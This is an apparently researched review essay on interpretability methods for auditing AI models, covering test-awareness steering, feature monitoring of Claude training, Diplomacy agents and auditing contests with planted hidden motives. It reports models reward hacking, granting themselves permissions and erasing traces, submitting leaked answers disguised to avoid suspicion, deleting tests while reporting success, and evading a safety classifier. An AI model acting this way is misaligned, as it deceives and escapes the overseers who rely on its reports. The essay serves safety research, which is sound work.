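There is good evidence that the model can recognise tests, since it often correctly identifies them in its output. AISI found that the checkpoint was about as good as earlier models at telling tests from real use when asked directly. Anthropic therefore thinks training mainly made the model pay more attention to something it could already detect. It is less certain that the chosen directions represent this recognition. The features respond to fakery, fiction and machine-written text, which are clues that a scenario is a test but also occur in ordinary conversations. Even a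 direction that detects tests well may have little influence on behaviour. In a small experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, *eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* found a direction that detected test framing with a score of about 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. It treats the direction's effect on deliberate underperformance as a separate question.

Suppression changed the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but possibly by damaging the model. The random controls are evidence against this on the honeypots. If each of the ten features ran on all 100 prompts, about 1,000 disturbed responses contained no misaligned action. But the controls were matched in length only to the SAE features, so they are weaker evidence about the contrasting-prompt directions, including the one that led to the deleted files. In that response the model also skipped the reasoning that normally accompanies such an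 action, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have impaired its thinking. The audit did not report how suppression affected the model on ordinary tasks. On Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found no significant change in scores on two tests of biology knowledge, which makes general damage less likely, at least for that model.

Later experiments cast more doubt on random controls. On Claude Opus 4.5, random features also increased misaligned behaviour in the multi-turn test, though by less than the chosen directions. According to a second-hand account by gentic.news, AISI replicated the work on the open model GLM-5 and found that unrelated directions, such as one about the placement of shelves, could change blackmail rates as much as directions about evaluations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) reports a consistent result,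 that perpendicular directions can have almost the same effect on outputs. A change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what a direction represents. A convincing control needs many random directions that match in how much they impair the model, as well as in length.

The third step fails if the suppressed directions also carry something else that keeps the model well behaved. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the texts that activate the features mention good or bad conduct. However, *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) finds that steering vectors made for other purposes partly line up with the direction for refusal, and that adding them changes how often attacks on a model succeed. Anthropic could have made a stronger check by measuring how much the 14 directions overlap with a refusal direction, and could have removed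 any overlap before steering.

This objection applies especially to the feature for fake or suspicious content. The feature promotes words such as "fraud" and "suspicious", and suspicion is useful outside tests too, since a model that can't notice anything suspicious may help a real fraudster. A later Anthropic system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, similarly suggests that the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, and may do this in real use as well. If so, suppression would make the model look worse than it is in practice. The suppression method could have the same effect because, unlike ablation, it pushes against a direction even where that direction is inactive, which may make the model more credulous than it ever is with real users.

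Suppression could also have left the model partly aware that it was being tested, which would make it look better than it is. The final model still mentioned testing in some steered responses. In *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Hua comments on the Claude Opus 4.5 experiment and suggests steering several layers at once until such mentions disappear. Another commenter replies that this might only make the model less willing to talk about tests, while unspoken awareness still influences its actions.

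Some of Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour on these tests probably depended on directions related to fakery and testing, but the amount varied greatly between tests. On the honeypots, the most effective suppression of these directions undid roughly three quarters of the difference from Claude Sonnet 4. On research sabotage it undid only a small part, and on financial crimes it had no effect. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, adds that the model improved on tests that looked just like ordinary use and so gave it nothing to recognise. The size and direction of the effect may also depend on the model. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), steering open models towards or away from test awareness changed their compliance with harmful requests, but not always in the same direction.

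### What changed after the audit

The audit did not stop or visibly alter the release. Anthropic used tests of dangerous capabilities to decide to release the model under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, which are precautions against misuse for weapons and similar dangers. The system card reports no changes to the model in response to the interpretability results.

The audit had more influence on how Anthropic interpreted its safety scores. The company acknowledged "some residual doubt" about several results but remained confident that the model was more honest and less harmful than its predecessors. Suppression supported that confidence by providing a rough worst case, in which the final model still behaved no worse than Claude Sonnet 4. Counting remarks about testing could have raised the doubt but could not have provided that comparison.

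Anthropic made more concrete changes to tests and training for later models. For Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, it withheld the full results of its agentic misalignment tests, which include the blackmail scenarios. The system card, quoted by Simon Willison, explains that the model often recognised these tests aloud and probably did so silently in other cases. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic stopped using the tests as its main evidence on this kind of risk. It also removed honeypot-like scenarios from the training data. Hua welcomed this change, arguing that a developer should not train on the kind of scenario it uses for testing. Anthropic gives both the remarks about testing and the internal findings as background to these decisions, so it isn't clear that the features were necessary for them.

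The training change only partly worked. An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned testing less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the final model mentioned it about as often as Sonnet 4.5 did. Anthropic suspects that training the model to think about the motives behind a request had encouraged it to consider that the request might be a test. Suppressing evaluation awareness changed Opus 4.5's behaviour noticeably less than Sonnet 4.5's, although the two audits did not use the same directions and tests. Anthropic used both suppression and checkpoint comparison again in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6.

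Developers may also be able to make models less likely to recognize a test by rewording it. In *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, awareness in open models depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. Removing instructions that prompted a model to reflect on its own thinking eliminated awareness even in capable models. Rewording a test doesn't require a dictionary of sparse features, but checking for unverbalized awareness afterwards still requires some way to read the model's activations.

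## Monitoring the training of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had compared a few checkpoints on fixed sets of text. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used sparse features to search the transcripts of training itself. Anthropic writes in the model's system card that it had not applied this kind of monitoring on such a scale before.

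### From transcripts to flags

Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from post-training, at a layer about two thirds of the way through. It then used an automated version of the contrastive method to find features for a chosen list of concepts, including unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the developers did not intend). The researchers also added features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.

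The monitoring had four steps:

1. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training, mainly from reinforcement learning.
2. They recorded the highest value that each watched feature reached anywhere in a transcript. They flagged the transcript if this value was in the top 1% compared with a calibration set.
3. A Claude-based pipeline sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. It removed groups in which the feature was active for an uninteresting reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story with a deceptive character.
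4. The pipeline then looked for concerning behaviour in the remaining groups, and the researchers read the worst ones themselves.

The threshold alone would flag many harmless transcripts. If 50 unrelated features each exceed their threshold in 1% of ordinary transcripts, at least one will do so in 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of them. Longer transcripts are also more likely to cause false alarms because they have more tokens on which a feature could reach a high value. If a transcript is ten times as long as those in the calibration set, a feature's chance of a false alarm could rise from 1% to almost 10%. Separating false alarms from real problems therefore depends largely on the sorting step, in which a language model reads the text, and the features are mainly used to select transcripts for that closer reading.

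### What the flags found

Anthropic describes three of many flagged episodes. In one, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched its computer for files about how its task would be scored. It eventually found them. In another, the model could not finish a browser task with the tools it had, so it found a way to run commands outside them. Features for stealthy investigation and bypassing security were active as it did this. A careful reader could have noticed both from the model's actions alone.

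The remaining example is a better argument for using features to monitor training. The model had to delete some files, but a bug in the training environment left it without a tool for deleting them. It emptied the files instead, which was a valid solution to the task. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing was active while it considered this plan. Anthropic worried that rewarding the episode could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as morally binding, and that this might generalise to other behaviour, as in emergent misalignment. A reviewer who read only the actions might have seen a reasonable workaround. The feature's activation drew attention to the faulty environment, though it does not prove that the model regarded the act as wrong.

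Anthropic does not report how many transcripts the features flagged or how many of those flags were useful. It does report rates from a separate review, in which Claude Opus 4.6 summarised several hundred thousand training transcripts and looked for surprising or concerning behaviour. The review found attempts to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of episodes and successful attempts in about 0.01%. In about 0.2%, Mythos Preview gained more access to its computer than the task allowed. This review found the most notable problem in training without needing a feature dictionary. To show what the features added, Anthropic would have to report how many serious episodes they flagged that the summaries missed.

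Neither method gave enough warning of the problems that appeared after Anthropic deployed the model internally. Anthropic began using an early version widely inside the company on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour safety review. It later saw a few dozen significant incidents, including leaks of internal material and attempts to obtain credentials. Anthropic had seen loosely similar reward hacking during training but could not tell how it would carry over to real use, and it acknowledges that it was unaware of the level of risk when it first deployed the model.

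### Intent and concealment

The researchers then used features to examine some of the incidents. In one coding session, the model gave itself permissions it was not supposed to have, then removed the traces and left a comment with a plausible technical reason for the removal. Features for strategic manipulation and concealed actions were active at the time, which suggests that the comment's explanation was incomplete. The action was already visible in the transcript, and the features added evidence about its purpose.

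In another session, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer anyway, probably by accident, since no concerning features were active while it wrote the search. Once the answer appeared, features for cheating and for having privileged information became strongly active. The model then submitted the leaked answer with a deliberately widened margin of error. It wrote in its reasoning that this was to avoid looking suspicious, so anyone reading that reasoning would have caught the concealment without using features.

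At one point during training, the model broke a test that had previously passed, deleted the test file despite an instruction not to modify such files, and reported success without mentioning the deletion. A feature for knowingly breaking rules was active. Anthropic's activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe activations in words, also produced descriptions of concern about a grader on about 10% of the tokens. The researchers found no SAE feature for this concern and suspect that their dictionary was too small to have learned one. Developers can't use features to monitor a concept that the dictionary lacks, even if the concept is on their list.

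### What drives destructive actions

Anthropic also collected transcripts from training and from Claude Code, its coding agent, to study why earlier versions of the model sometimes took destructive or overly aggressive actions to finish a task. In one session, the model lacked the credentials it needed, and the user objected that it had managed the task before. It then searched for credentials in places it had no permission to use. Features for security risks and unsafe code were active, along with features for persisting after failure, trying a fallback method and discovering a reward. The researchers concluded that the model represented its actions as risky, but they found no clear evidence that it represented them as wrong.

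A second case shows how easily people can read too much into feature labels. A safety classifier blocked part of a script, and the model wrote another version that would have had the same effect. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, although the text mentioned none of these. But the activation verbaliser described the model as treating its solution as legitimate. The researchers conclude that the features tracked the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. After the classifier blocked the second version too, the model wrote a clean script.

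To look for causes, the researchers cut real Claude Code transcripts just before a destructive action, such as deleting files the user had not asked to delete, and had the model continue each one many times. The model was less likely to take the action if it first wrote out some reasoning. The researchers then steered it with SAE features, persona vectors, and emotion vectors, which they computed from the model's activations on stories about characters feeling a particular emotion.

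The reliable effects that Anthropic reports came from these vectors:

| Steering towards | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as peaceful or relaxed | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration or paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as perfectionist or cautious | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared in unsteered transcripts, where the positive emotion vectors were more active, and the other two groups less active, before a destructive action than before the model stopped to reason in a similar situation. This makes it less likely that the steering results were only a side effect of disturbing the model. SAE features helped describe the behaviour in this experiment, but simple averages of activations were more useful for identifying what influenced it.

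### The double role of transgressive-action features

Steering with features for forbidden or dangerous actions had more complicated effects. In the missing-credentials session, suppressing the feature for unsafe and risky code made the model search for credentials less often, because it pursued the task by ordinary means and did not consider the risky method. Strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model increasingly recognised the action as unsafe and refused. In some other situations, moderate strengthening made the bad action more common before stronger steering led to refusals.

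An example shows how this can happen. Suppose the model considers a forbidden action in 20% of cases and refuses in 10% of those, so it takes the action in 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%, of cases. If moderate steering raises these figures to 60% and 20%, the rate rises to 48%. If strong steering raises them to 90% and 95%, the rate falls to 4.5%, because the model considers the action more often but refuses in nearly all of those cases.

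Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the action and a negative judgment of it. As evidence, it reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature for risky code all represent intense negative emotions. But even the closest three, for "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", have a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the feature, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. A simpler explanation for the refusals may be that the feature represents the danger of the code and the model has learned to refuse dangerous requests. The detailed steering curve also comes from only one transcript.

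Under either explanation, a high reading on such a feature may come just before the model misbehaves or just before it refuses, so the developer has to read what follows to find out which. Training the feature to stay low, as SASFT does with features for unwanted languages, would also be risky because it might weaken the model's ability to recognise a dangerous action and refuse it.

### How post-training changed the behaviour

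The researchers next tested whether post-training had created the bad behaviour or the base model already had it. They cut misaligned transcripts just before the bad action and had the base and final models continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often than the base model, but was modestly less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. The comparison is imperfect because the post-trained model had written the opening of each transcript, which may have led the base model towards the same misbehaviour.

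Features did not explain these changes well. Steering with a given feature often had different effects at different points in post-training, so a rise in the feature's activity did not have a fixed meaning. The researchers also found no clear relationship between how much a feature's activity changed and how strongly it influenced behaviour. Vetter and colleagues had the same difficulty when they ranked features in misaligned open models.

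Searching the training data was sometimes more useful. The researchers looked for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour, and in some cases found training data that had rewarded closely related actions. This search takes little computation and leads directly to data that a developer can remove or correct. The persona vectors did show one general change, an increase in activity related to careful work between the base model and the final one.

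### Unspoken awareness of tests

Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. This figure appears to come from the activation verbaliser, not from sparse features. Anthropic applied the verbaliser at the start of each of the model's turns, and a language model checked the descriptions for signs of evaluation awareness. Anthropic found no unspoken awareness in 71.3% of separate conversations, which leaves 28.7%.

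The rate was much lower for single turns, of which 7.6% showed awareness, spoken or unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The two rates are compatible because a conversation counts if any of its turns shows awareness. If each of four turns independently had a 7.6% chance of showing awareness, 27% of conversations would contain at least one such turn.

The researchers checked for false alarms in 465 transcripts of real Claude Code use. The verbaliser indicated awareness in seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. This low rate supports the method, although ordinary coding may be less likely to cause false alarms than the tense scenarios in the tests. Results from a probe built from contrasting prompts matched the verbaliser's only weakly, so the 29% figure depends heavily on one tool. Suppressing directions related to evaluation awareness again increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour,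 mainly cooperation with misuse.

### Monitoring in later Claude models

Anthropic continued to monitor features for Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, which was released in May 2026. The system card for Opus 4.8 describes the same list of concepts and the same 99th-percentile rule. Distress features helped find episodes of "answer thrashing", in which the model switches repeatedly between answers. Features for cheating and evaluation awareness helped find solutions built around a narrow test case and decisions based on what seemed likely to satisfy a grader instead of what was correct.

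Anthropic also started from transcripts that other methods had flagged, and gave a Claude-based investigator tools for searching the features active in them. The investigator looked for conflicts between the model's activations and its stated reasoning. In one transcript, the model described an image that the user had never attached, while a "missing attachment" feature was active. In another, the model gave up a correct claim after a user objected, while a "not legitimate" feature was active. Anthropic interprets such cases as knowing dishonesty. These cases would be stronger evidence of that if ablating the features changed the answers.

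Anthropic used an activation verbaliser instead of the dictionary to search for unspoken thoughts about graders. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and decoded activations at 50 random tokens in each. About 5% of episodes showed signs of such thoughts when neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In about 0.5% of all episodes, the thoughts seemed aimed at exploiting the grader. The company calls these results preliminary and does not trust the exact rates.

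In June 2026, Anthropic again reported automated monitoring of internal activations, this time for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. It looked for unspoken awareness of misbehaviour and of being tested or graded, and for negative reactions and reasons for stopping tasks early. Awareness of graders increased during training and varied between groups of coding environments. A developer could use such differences to find environments whose scoring rules need checking.

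Anthropic says that it sometimes corrected training problems revealed by feature monitoring, for both Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. It does not identify the problems or say whether it changed data, environments or scoring, so outsiders cannot judge how much the corrections helped. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's cyber capabilities, not because of this monitoring.

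Anthropic also says that it never used feature activity directly as a training signal, which reduces the risk that a model will learn to evade detection by the features. A weaker form of the risk remains, because developers who keep changing the training environments until the flags stop may end up with a model that misbehaves without triggering them.

### Watching agents learn Diplomacy

Outside researchers can monitor a training run without a feature dictionary for the model being trained. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied agents learning Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and compete for territory. They trained Qwen3-235B in two runs of 25 steps each, which produced 6,400 game transcripts. They then ran the transcripts through a separate model, Gemma 3 27B, and used a Gemma Scope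 2 dictionary of about 262,000 features to break down its activations. As in the work of Jiang and colleagues, the features describe the text, so they can't reveal reasoning that Qwen didn't write down.

The researchers looked for features in the agent's own messages and actions that became more or less common during training. Single features were often uninformative, so the researchers used a language model to remove these and group the rest into broader hypotheses. One group showed that the agent increasingly spoke like Napoleon and used royal titles. Others concerned ultimatums, language switching and corrections to its own reasoning.

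Features also revealed reward hacking. The agent earned a small reward for each message during some phases of the game, and it learned to send duplicates. It started writing duplicate diary entries as well, although these earned nothing. A simple text search confirmed both patterns. The duplicate diary entries, which surprised the researchers, suggest that a habit learned from a faulty reward can spread to similar actions. The researchers did not repeat the run with a corrected reward.

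In a comparison of the two runs, features signaled failure earlier than the reward did. One run kept improving while the other stalled, but their rewards looked alike until step 9. A classifier using 20 features began to separate them at step 6. Nearly all of this signal came from one feature, for correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Someone who knew to look could have gotten the same warning by counting uses of that tool. The comparison covered only two runs, both already finished, so it doesn't show how often such a difference would predict failure.

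Yan and colleagues compared the features with hypotheses that language models produced by summarising the transcripts. Three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated how helpful the hypotheses seemed. Language-model judges and 32 volunteers then guessed which of two short excerpts came from later in training, with and without a hypothesis. The last column below is an unweighted average over the hypotheses tested.

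| Source of hypotheses | Rated helpful by developers | Significantly helped the judges | Average change in volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single features | 63% | 9 of 20 | Not tested |
| Grouped features | 85% | 26 of 29 | +9 points |
| Summaries | 90% | 3 of 14 | −17 points |

The developers preferred the summaries, but these helped the judges and volunteers least. The format partly explains this, because a short excerpt rarely shows a long-term strategy. The format also favoured the features, since one excerpt in each pair came from text where the feature was active. Even a feature equally common early and late in training could have helped under this rule. When the researchers chose both excerpts at random, the average improvement was about the same for summaries and only slightly smaller for features, so the selection doesn't seem to explain the whole result.

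Seven of the 12 grouped features tested improved the volunteers' accuracy, and five reduced it. A hypothesis about dividing the map into spheres of influence raised accuracy by 52 points. One about foreign languages helped the language-model judges but lowered the volunteers' accuracy by 28 points, in part because several pairs contained no foreign text. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are imprecise.

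The researchers also added ten of the hypotheses to the instructions of an untrained Qwen3 model, and its average game score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They describe ten games with the added instructions and ten without, and report a p-value of 0.006, but their test statistic matches 20 games in each group. With ten games in each group, the p-value would be slightly above 0.05, assuming the reported spreads are standard deviations. The researchers did not compare the hypotheses with ordinary strategy advice, which could have helped just as much.

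## Auditing contests that test whether features help find a planted fault

In an auditing contest, one team trains a model to have a particular fault, and investigators who don't know the fault try to find it with whatever tools the organisers allow. Because the organisers know the fault, they can compare how often investigators find it with each set of tools. In a real training run, by contrast, a developer who uses features to find problems doesn't learn how many the features missed.

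### A hidden motive with many symptoms

For the best-known contest, held in 2025, Marks and co-workers at Anthropic planted a fault by training a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do whatever it predicts a reward model will score highly. A reward model grades answers during reinforcement learning, and its grades don't always match what users want.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the fault was planted in two stages. The model first trained on text that included invented documents about a made-up University of Oxford paper, which claimed that all reward models share 52 preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes and disliking advice to see a doctor. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

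An investigator who notices that the model puts chocolate in every recipe has found only a symptom. To win, the investigator must discover that the model has learned that its odd habits exploit errors in reward models. The contest therefore tests whether a tool helps investigators trace scattered behaviours to a common cause, which developers also need to identify to correct the training.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human researchers that took part found the hidden objective. Skilled people could therefore solve the problem, but four teams are far too few to measure what any one tool contributed. With three successes in four attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 19% to 99%. If the tool made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, a single team working without the tool would still be the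 one that failed one time in four.

Adding more teams is difficult. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that investigators differ in skill, that nobody can repeat a contest after learning the answer, and that recruiting enough experts for meaningful statistics is nearly impossible.

### Language models as investigators

In July 2025, Anthropic replaced the human teams with a language model that could talk to the target, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers can run such a model, usually called an agent, as many times as they like, starting from scratch each time. In one example, the agent used an interpretability tool to generate the hypothesis that the target recommends bottled water too often, then confirmed it by talking to the target.

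A single agent found the hidden motive in 13% of attempts. It often got stuck on an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the rate to 42%. If each agent succeeded independently 13% of the time, at least one of four would succeed 43% of the time, although a pooled system must also recognise which agent is right. Anthropic developed and tested the agent on the same contest, so both rates may be too high.

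The SAE's contribution was narrower than Anthropic suggested when it described interpretability tools and a search of the training data by meaning as key to winning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed when the SAE's training data excluded the invented documents. They suggest the SAE may have served mainly as a complicated way of searching for the incriminating data. A developer who has the data could search it directly, and an SAE trained on general text would not have helped.

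### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

A test with one planted fault can't show whether a tool works in general. AuditBench contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in certain contexts. For example, some versions favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others give overly positive feedback only to Anthropic researchers.

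Sheshadri and colleagues planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that display the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another set on 40,000 invented documents describing researchers discovering the behaviour in the model. Many of the resulting models confessed to the planted behaviour. In the first release of the benchmark, the confession rate was about 9% of test prompts for models trained on conversations and about 51% for those trained on documents.

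A second round of training therefore taught the models not to confess their planted behaviours, again in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning trained them on answers with the confession removed. A stronger method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), also used the confessions as examples to avoid. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them matched the planted behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, 11,648 in all. Every set let it hold an ordinary conversation with the target, and 12 of the 13 added one more tool. The table gives the overall success rates that Sheshadri and colleagues report for tools in their corrected results.

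| Tool added to conversation | What it provides | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| Automated text completion | The target continues many plain-text openings written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | The target writes what a user might say, in many settings | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | The target continues many answers whose first words are already fixed | 51.6% |
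| The same three tools without the helper model | The agent has to think of each input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri | Summaries of tests run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Answers with and without a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use activations. They work by taking the target out of its usual role as an assistant, in which it has learned to hide the fault. Their advantage depends heavily on how the fault was planted. Automated text completion succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of attempts on the two groups trained on documents, which implies an average of about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations.

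### What the SAE added

To build the SAE tool, the researchers ran each target on 50 general questions and recorded the 50 most active features at every token in one layer. A language model removed features for syntax and discarded tokens whose features had no common theme. The agent received the remaining feature labels as a fixed list. It couldn't look up features on its own prompts, as a human investigator would want to do, so the experiment tests only a limited use of a dictionary. The dictionary was also a public one made for the original Llama model.

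Within these limits, the SAE provided little benefit on any of the four groups of models. Sheshadri and colleagues tested four other tools that use activations:

- the honesty steering vector;
- a second steering vector, meant to encourage confessions;
- the logit lens;
- activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations.

On models trained on documents and then fine-tuned to keep the secret, the five tools together averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for conversation alone. On the matching models trained on conversations, the tools made almost no difference. On the models trained with KTO to hide the secret, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

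The best case for the SAE was a model that is sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in one of 16 attempts using conversation alone and in eight of 16 when it also had the SAE. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about particular laws until the bias appeared. A gain this large would be unlikely to arise by chance in any one comparison, but the researchers picked this case from 56 models, and a few large gains could arise by chance among that many. The agent found the behaviour more often with other tools than with the SAE, succeeding in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 each with automated prefilling and text completion.

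### Good evidence that agents do not use

Some tools produced relevant evidence without helping the agent find the planted fault. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. One target model wrote programs that pass a fixed set of tests without solving the problem. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which are closely related to this fault, but the agent asked only general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the fault itself.

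The agent also misread evidence from outputs. Petri's summaries of a model that grows more cheerful during a conversation described the rising enthusiasm directly, but the agent took it for flattery. Recognising that evidence fits a known fault is much easier than thinking of the fault unprompted. Anthropic's researchers had the easier task with Claude Sonnet 4.5, since they already suspected that it could tell when it was being tested.

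Agents also neglected useful tools. They never used plain text completion in two thirds of the attempts where it was available. The version with a helper model did much better because it generated varied inputs without relying on the agent to think of them. SAE tools might be improved in a similar way, for example by automatically turning each cluster of features into several test prompts, but AuditBench did not include such a tool.

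Extra evidence can harm an audit by drawing attention away from better ideas. With Petri's summaries, the agent found a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17 without them, but it found an excessive concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. Agents that read the summaries asked the target about a third as many questions. Honesty steering caused a similar problem by making models admit to faults they didn't have.

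### Explanations that must rebuild the activation

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, produce a few short passages of text, whereas an SAE gives an investigator dozens of separate labels to interpret. An NLA consists of two language models. The activation verbaliser turns an activation into a written explanation, and the activation reconstructor is trained to rebuild the activation from that explanation alone. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error, as it does for an SAE, but the explanation replaces the list of active features. Anthropic also used the activation verbaliser in its audit of Claude Mythos Preview.

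The reconstructor can adjust its weights directly to reduce the error. But the verbaliser's output is a series of separate word choices, so it is trained by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward.

This objective doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a code that people couldn't read. To avoid this, the researchers first fine-tuned both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and they penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far. In early runs without this fine-tuning, the text sometimes became garbled even as the reconstruction improved. The researchers tested the final versions by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

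But the starting summaries may have introduced a bias. The researchers asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of a text, so the verbaliser began by learning another model's guesses. The NLAs explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations after this first stage and 60% to 80% at the end of training, which left 20% to 40% unexplained.

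### The hidden motive, with and without training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues retested the model with the hidden motive, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the investigator. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that did not include the invented Oxford documents. This test was stricter than the 2025 one, because neither tool could succeed just by finding the documents in its own training text.

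In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), agents without access to the target's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias that connects them. In a typical win, the agent got the target to show one of its habits, then found a reference to known reward-model biases in the NLA's explanations of the response.

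When agents could also search all the target's training data, the NLA still raised their success rate and the SAE still didn't. When they could search only the pretraining text, they did better than with all the data, and the NLA no longer helped. The agents expected the cause to lie in the later stages of training and searched those first if they could. With only the pretraining text, they searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost at once. A better search plan therefore helped at least as much as a better interpretability tool.

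Three aspects of the experiment favoured the NLA. First, it started as a copy of the target, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the invented paper, while the SAE had to learn from general text. This advantage is legitimate, since a developer can also copy its own model. Second, and more seriously, the researchers used a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model revealed specific habits but not the motive, and someone investigating an unknown fault would not know which layer to choose. Third, the researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, after finding that the earlier rules undervalued it.

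Even with these advantages, the NLA failed in at least 85% of attempts without training data. The rate can't be compared with the 13% from 2025 either, because the investigating model and its software were different.

### Tracing stray Russian to its source

NLAs also helped researchers investigate a fault that nobody had planted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case, their explanations referred to Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne".

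The researchers then examined five conversations, in each of which the model switched to a different language. In all five, the explanations mentioned the coming language long before the model used it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The model seemed to have inferred from weak clues that the user's native language was not English.

This suggested an unusual error in the fine-tuning data. If someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the answer in the original language, the model would learn to guess which language the prompt came from. The researchers searched for such examples and found them. Deng and colleagues had seen a similar early rise in a feature for Chinese, but they responded by training the model to reduce that feature's activation. The Claude investigation went further by tracing the problem to faulty data, which a developer can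 repair.

The published account does not report whether removing the examples and retraining fixed the fault, which would be the strongest confirmation. A program that compares the language of each prompt with that of its response could also have found the examples, without access to the model's activations. Developers might reasonably try that first for this fault, but the explanations gave a specific reason to expect mismatched pairs.

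### Invented details and high costs

NLA explanations often contain false statements. In one example, a verbaliser produced the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text. Another explanation, for a text about Korean history, named a Korean historical source that the text never mentioned. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recur at several nearby tokens are more often true. Further training did not noticeably reduce the share of false claims.

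The reconstruction test is only a weak check for such errors. Deleting a true statement from an explanation usually makes the rebuilt activation worse than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to judge individual statements. Investigators can check a quotation against the text, but they need another method to confirm a claim about the model's reasoning because they have no such reference for it.

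Sparse features can help confirm an NLA's explanations. In another investigation, Claude Opus 4.6 ignored a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 and reported the correct answer, 491. The NLA explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the calculator. Attribution with SAE features supported this account, since a feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active while the model read the question.

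The computation NLAs require also limits where developers can use them. A verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about 5 million tokens of output. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning alone took 1.5 days on 16 high-end graphics processors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider NLAs too computationally demanding to run on every token of a production training run, whereas SAEs and linear probes might need little enough computation.

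### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

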